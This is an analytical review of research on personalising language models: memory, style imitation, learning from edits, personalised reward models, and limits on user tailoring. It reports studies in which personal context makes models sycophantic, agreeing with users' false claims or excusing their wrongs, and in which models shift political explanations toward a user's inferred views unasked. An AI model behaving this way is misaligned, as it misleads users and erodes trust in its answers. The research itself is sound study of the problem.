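Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested chatbot memory with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a control group's received neither. Compared with the control group, both personalised groups felt that their chatbot knew them better, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but did not rate it more useful, competent or appropriate. After the first session, they were also less inclined to follow its advice. The memory group's chatbot had no summaries to use in that session, so its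 instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

The study mainly tested whether a chatbot does better when it remembers facts about someone's life. A chatbot that had learned to be brief with a particular user might have done better.

### Samples of the user's writing

People who can't describe their style can provide examples of it. The simplest method is to paste some of a user's texts into the prompt and ask for another in the same style. Wang and colleagues tested this with 400 ordinary authors. Each model received five texts by an author and a summary of another, then wrote the summarised text in the author's style. The researchers trained classifiers on the authors' real writing, and the table shows how often the true author was among a classifier's top five predictions.

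| Genre | Number of authors | Author's real texts | GPT-4o with five samples | GPT-4o with the summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8% | 59.7% | 28.6% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7% | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5% | 39.4% | 17.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The news result is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because GPT-4o did almost as well without any writing samples. Each journalist covered particular subjects, so the classifier could often identify the author from the topic. Samples helped much more with emails and blogs, although the imitations of bloggers remained far from the originals.

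Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the results. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse. For emails, the average for three models fell from 69% to 36%, possibly because similar texts show less of an author's range. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study had no large-scale test with human readers.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, suspected that putting samples of a user's writing in a prompt can't overcome the style a model has learned from preference training, so they trained the model on the samples instead. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the user's text is better than anything the model writes. After brief fine-tuning on the samples, the model writes several responses to the same prompts. DITTO pairs each sample with these responses, treating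 the sample as the preferred text, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO. The updated model then writes new responses, and the process repeats. DITTO also pairs newer responses with older ones and prefers the newer, assuming that the model is improving. A handful of samples can therefore produce a large set of pairs without more work from the user.

Sixteen people tested the method on emails. Each chose four writing tasks and supplied two sample emails for each of two tasks. They then compared emails that different systems had written for the other two tasks, without knowing which system had written each email.

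| System | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the samples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no personal information | 27.3% |

Shaikh and colleagues found that samples did better than self-written prompts, and they take this as a sign that people struggle to put their preferences into words. But samples won 66 of 128 comparisons and self-written prompts won 60 of 128, a difference that could easily be chance. DITTO's advantage is clearer, and more striking because the researchers ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4's emails contained stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" more often than DITTO's did.

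The researchers also compared writing samples with preference pairs. One of them supplied four sample emails and separately judged 500 pairs of responses. Training on pairs from the original model never came close to DITTO's result with the four emails. Even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the emails, it took more than 500 of them to match DITTO. A pair provides little information about the user's voice if neither response has it. The comparison involved only one person, who also helped design the method.

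Training has drawbacks that prompting avoids. DITTO took about 15 minutes on seven samples, while ordinary fine-tuning took two minutes. The trained models also lost some general abilities, and often refused to write computer programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." DITTO stores what it learns in a small set of added parameters, so a system can avoid this loss by switching them off for other tasks.

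### Corrections to drafts

People who use a language model for writing often correct its drafts anyway, so a system can learn from their edits without asking for extra work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that turns edits into written descriptions of what the user wants.

For each new task, CIPHER retrieves the preferences it inferred from the most similar earlier tasks, for example the closest five. A language model combines these preferences into one description, which CIPHER adds to the prompt for the new draft. If the user then changes the draft by more than a set amount, the language model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it with the task. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it just used.

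The main test used GPT-4 to simulate a user with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and playful stories for news. The table shows the total number of tokens the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 drafts.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for every task | 57,915 | 26,852 |
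| Past edits pasted into the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. Using a single description for every task increased the editing of summaries. Similarly, the notes file in MemPABench caused mistakes by carrying preferences from one setting to another. CIPHER still required about five times as much editing as a prompt that stated the true preference.

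The evidence from real people is more limited. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on pasted edits. They judged general quality, not how well the summaries matched their own taste.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of these methods with human editors. Participants revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers, and 30 people remained after the researchers excluded those who had rushed or had not changed the first summary. Adding past edits to the prompt did not significantly reduce later editing. A running list of inferred preferences did, but only eight people tested it, and all of them seem to have simply cut sentences. This method could also fail on obvious preferences. One user's list correctly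 noted that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it did not include the lengths, so later summaries were no shorter.

GPT-4o was a poor substitute for these editors. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88.

A more basic problem is that people leave in phrases they would never have written. In Baumler, Bao and colleagues' *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people worked on texts where their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies, writing some without help and editing AI drafts of others. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, as measured by a model trained to recognise authors. One participant changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". But the edited texts remained closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing.

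The participants felt that their edited texts represented them as well as those they wrote alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft in future. The style measure may have picked up features they didn't care about, and their unaided texts were for different tasks. But a system that treats unchanged text as approved, as CIPHER does, could learn the model's style as the user's preference. Some people also hardly edit at all. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked writers to edit AI paragraphs until the paragraphs reflected their own opinions, but the edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected.

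### Comparison with a personalised reward model

These methods need much less preparation than a personalised reward model, which usually has to learn from many people's choices before it can adapt to one person. Several of them also leave a written record that the user can correct.

| Method | What the user supplies | Main cost | Can the user read and correct what it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
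| Standing instruction or preset | a few sentences, or one menu choice | a longer prompt for every reply | yes for an instruction; a preset can only be switched |
| Memory | ordinary conversations | storage, and a longer prompt | yes, if it is stored as text and the product displays it |
| Samples in the prompt | about five texts | a much longer prompt | no, but the user can replace the samples |
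| DITTO | four to seven texts | 15 minutes of training, and extra parameters for each user | no |
| CIPHER | corrections to drafts | up to three extra model calls per draft | yes |
| Personalised reward model | often 5 to 30 choices | shared training, then sampling drafts or training a policy | usually not, unless it uses a written profile |

Kirk and colleagues' experiment allows a partial comparison between describing the user in a prompt and fine-tuning with a learned vector. Some participants' prompts contained only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, and took about 175 tokens. Others added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's stated preferences and past conversations, for a total of about 581 tokens. On average, participants rated the demographic version 52 out of 100, the version with a profile 59 and the fine-tuned model 65. The fine-tuned model's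 personal information took up the space of ten tokens.

The fine-tuned model's lead over the original was about six points, so the original must have scored about 59 as well. The written profile therefore seems to have added nothing, and demographic details alone made replies worse. Length explains much of the prompted models' poor results. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original and 355 for the fine-tuned models, and people tended to choose longer replies. After an adjustment for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the original when people chose a favourite. The experiment used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and stronger models might make better use of a profile.

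People are more comfortable with personalisation when they supply the information deliberately. Participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of methods based on stated preferences or ratings of replies at 74.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other information about the person. They considered chat history useful but felt it gave them less control. Many people will also correct a written record if they can. When participants reread their 2023 statements about how an AI should behave, 46.8% edited them, though most changes were small.

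## Whether a model should follow individual taste

Even a system that learned someone's taste perfectly might be wrong to act on all of it. Gârbacea (2026) makes the fullest case for doing so in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a pooled reward hides disagreement and gives the reward model an ambiguous target, which creates more errors for training to exploit.

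### The case against pooling

The claim about hidden disagreement holds up best. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. As with the cover letters, hard training would exaggerate this split. With β at 0.1, a policy that began with an even mix of the two would end up giving direct answers 98% of the time. Gârbacea also says pooling produces answers that satisfy everyone partly and no one fully, but under the Borda count a compromise answer wins only if readers like it.

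Whether a model should follow individual taste depends on what people disagree about. If 40% of annotators like caveats, a model that ignores their preference serves them badly, but if 40% believed a false claim about vaccines, the model should ignore that belief. Disagreements about values are harder to handle. People who disagree about assisted dying may all want a fair account of their own view, but it doesn't follow that each should hear only that view. Preference pairs don't record whether a choice reflects taste, factual belief or values, so a reward model trained on one person's choices may learn their politics along with their taste for short replies.

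The claim about uncertainty is less accurate. Training on pooled preferences has a definite target, and the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* scored pairs that annotators disagreed on almost as decisively as pairs they agreed on. A developer could reduce this misplaced confidence by recording how annotators split, without learning any individual's taste.

Gârbacea's argument is weakest on exploitation. Over-optimisation can occur without contradictory labels, though such labels may well create false patterns. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, a single reference model labelled all the judges' training pairs, yet one policy still raised its judge's score while its stories got worse by the reference model's standard. A personal reward is learned from much less data than a pooled one, so it could easily contain more errors.

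### Whether personalisation is worth the trouble

One objection to personalisation is that a shared model already serves hundreds of millions of people well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing better to compare it with, and that averages hide people with unusual tastes. Participants in *PRISM-X* could compare the two, and on average rated the personalised model less than two points out of 100 above the pooled one. That small average gain could still include a few people who gained a lot, so it does not refute Gârbacea's point about unusual tastes.

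Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. Gârbacea cites S-LoRA, a system that can run thousands of small add-ons to a model on one graphics processor, so each user could have their own add-on.

Critics also say that preferences are too unstable to train on. Gârbacea answers that some, including communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, depend on the situation. But the same paper also lists formality among the preferences that can shift with urgency or mood, so a system that treats a taste for formality as permanent would sometimes misjudge what the user wants.

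The most serious objection is that a model with a detailed profile of someone could manipulate them. Gârbacea accepts this danger but argues that pooled models also influence people, by making them more alike, and cites a finding that essays staying neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models. The finding shows that pooled models aren't neutral, but not that they are as dangerous as personalised ones, because a model that knows nothing about a user can't target that person's particular weaknesses.

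### Agreement with users' mistakes

A model fitted to what someone rewards could learn to flatter that person. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that people reward agreement only weakly on average. In Arena votes, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 16% and 14%. The rest were ties, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But a pooled reward balances people who like flattery against people who don't, while a personal reward for someone who likes flattery includes no one else's preferences to offset theirs.

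The best experiments on this question put personal information in the prompt without changing the reward. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without personal information, and the change in percentage points when the model had either a student's conversations or a short profile extracted from them.

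| Model | No personal information | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain why it often had more effect than the conversations it summarised. Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised Gemini's figure by 9 points and Llama's by 15.

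Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users, each inviting the model to agree with a claim it should question. They tested every model with the user's own profile and, as a control, with another person's. Across 14 models, putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while another person's profile changed little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

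Personal context can weaken a model's judgement in some roles but not in others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personal context made replies more emotionally supportive in every setting, but made models more independent when giving personal advice and less independent in debates.

These profiles covered much more than a person's taste in writing. A setting that recorded only a preference for short sentences might not affect how much the model agrees with the user, but neither Jain's team nor Bhattacharjee's tested one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out of the prompt when a task calls for correcting the user. That would be easier if the system stored style preferences separately.

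### What a record of taste reveals

Personalisation requires a company to keep information about its users, and that information can reveal more than they meant to share. Gârbacea warns that a system could infer political views, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences, including those about communication style.

Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess each student's politics from the two weeks of ordinary queries. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. When a model had guessed correctly, its explanations of political topics also moved closer to the student's views, though nobody had asked for this. The shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

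Gârbacea wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. This is simple for a written profile, although anyone who obtains the profile can read it too. A few numerical weights reveal less at a glance, but the user can't check them either. If a company has trained a model on someone's choices, deleting the records doesn't remove their influence on the model. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that it is unclear how anyone could enforce a legal right to be forgotten against such a model.

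### The writer's taste and the reader's

Much of what people write with a language model is for someone else to read. A manager who likes curt messages may still want to send an apologetic one to a team that has worked three weekends in a row. A doctor may enjoy long explanations from a chatbot, but the GP who receives the doctor's discharge note needs three lines.

A personalised reward model usually learns from choices people make as readers of a chatbot's replies. If the system applies the same taste to everything it drafts, it will write condolence letters in the style its user likes for cooking tips. In a wedding speech, however, the writer's own voice matters a great deal. A system therefore needs information about a text's audience to determine whose taste should count, and a record of the user's past choices may not contain it.

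Organisations also have a claim on how a model writes. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a company that requires personalised models to follow its style guide, and note the commercial risk of letting staff generate rude messages.

### Personalising within bounds

To reconcile these claims, Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules, where lower tiers cannot override higher ones. The last column applies their scheme to the hospital.

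| Tier | Who decides | What it covers | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | the company that provides the model | content that is very likely illegal, such as threats of violence | no threats, whatever the user asks |
| Two | that company, or the one that builds the application | its own restrictions and requirements | every discharge note names any drug the ward stopped |
| Three | the user | personal preferences within those limits | short sentences and no greeting |

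They separate preferences about communication, such as length and formality, from values and from knowledge about the user. They consider tone and style low-risk, so users might have complete freedom over both. Someone could have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, for example, but not a racist one.

The scheme doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bad medical advice, for example, is often legal, so Tier One wouldn't necessarily cover it, and a company would then have to add a rule at Tier Two. Kirk and colleagues also leave open how to decide which rules belong in which tier.

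Gârbacea is stricter, arguing that accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone, that value-laden subjects need safeguards, and that users can freely adjust tone, length, format and technical level. These limits rest on the principle that people may personalise what mainly affects themselves. That principle doesn't fully justify them, because a wrong answer about someone's own medicine usually harms mainly that person, yet they still can't personalise accuracy. A better test of whether a change is only stylistic is whether it could alter what the reader believes or does.

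### When tone changes the content

Suppose someone with diabetes asks about a sudden shower of dark spots in one eye, which can be a sign of bleeding or a torn retina. A model might answer in any of these ways:

- "Go to an emergency eye clinic today."
- "New spots are very common and usually harmless. If they keep bothering you, an eye clinic can take a look."
- "New spots are frightening, and you were right to ask. Please go to an emergency eye clinic today, even if nothing hurts."

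The gentle second answer still mentions the clinic, but it drops the deadline and makes the visit optional. The third is just as kind, but it keeps the deadline and makes clear that the patient needs to go. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* warns that reassurance can be unsafe if it plays down sudden symptoms or delays a referral. Checking whether an answer contains a warning wouldn't catch this problem. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test of how models respond to pressure from patients, found that many unsafe answers contained cautious language but still gave the patient a way to go ahead or put off care.

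A taste for plain, confident prose can cause the opposite error. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise clinical notes for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models often kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five of the marked expressions into definite statements, such as changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this.

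Length is even harder to treat as pure style. A forty-word answer about a drug has to leave out some of its side effects, so a user who asks for brevity is also choosing to get less information.

#### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether developers can change a model's tone alone. GPT-4o rewrote the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to be warmer while preserving their exact meaning. Five models trained on these replies gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Three of the models were also trained on cold, concise versions of the same conversations, and their error rates ended up between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than before. The researchers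 suspect that models learn to avoid contradiction along with warmth because the two often go together in human writing.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained models on about 16,000 conversations from the same source and found that the original replies, with no change of tone, did about as much damage as warm ones. A Llama model's truthfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between casual conversations and the tests. That mismatch does not easily explain why the cold models lost little, since they learned from the same conversations as the warm ones. Reply quality could explain the difference, because the originals came from early versions of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies.

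Shi and colleagues then used training data that resembled the tests. Training on uniformly warm replies now left mathematics scores nearly unchanged, but it lowered a score for honesty under pressure in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama. Training on replies with a tone suited to each task, such as warm for emotional support and firm for users seeking agreement, led to better honesty scores in every model. The firm replies may have differed in content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The results still suggest caution about a personal setting for warmth, because such a setting applies the same tone to every task.

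#### Holding the content fixed

Prompting seems to do less damage than training. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses when they prompted for warmth. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), prompts for empathy changed the style of clinical answers without substantially altering their meaning, although an overall measure of meaning could miss the loss of a single word such as "today".

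A safer procedure is to settle the content before the style. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) includes instructions for making a doctor's reply warmer without adding facts, advice or warnings. A personalised system could write a standard answer, restyle it for the user, and then check that the action, the deadline and the degree of certainty are unchanged.

Readers may also be less sensitive to tone than these examples imply. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. Their trust depended strongly on accuracy and little on whether the wording was confident or tentative. The scenarios did not vary tone independently of accuracy, so this result is only suggestive.

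### The value of a common default

Some people defend a shared model because regulators can't easily inspect models that all behave differently, and users don't know what to expect from them. Gârbacea replies that fixed bounds solve these problems, and that existing models already behave inconsistently. But somebody still has to check that the bounds hold, and ten style settings with three options each give 59,049 combinations. Kirk and colleagues also note that a system that keeps learning from its users is harder to oversee because it keeps changing.

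A good default serves people who never adjust anything and new users the system knows nothing about. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are comfortable with technology. When everyone uses the same model, people can also compare answers and recognise a fault that someone else has reported. But a fault in the default reaches everyone at once, as the flattering GPT-4o update did.

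The same survey warns that personalised content could fragment public debate. This is a stronger argument for giving users the same content than for giving them the same tone. Two people can still debate a tax proposal if one has read the facts in a brisk tone and the other in a friendly one. Debate is harder if each person's model has left out the facts that person would dislike.
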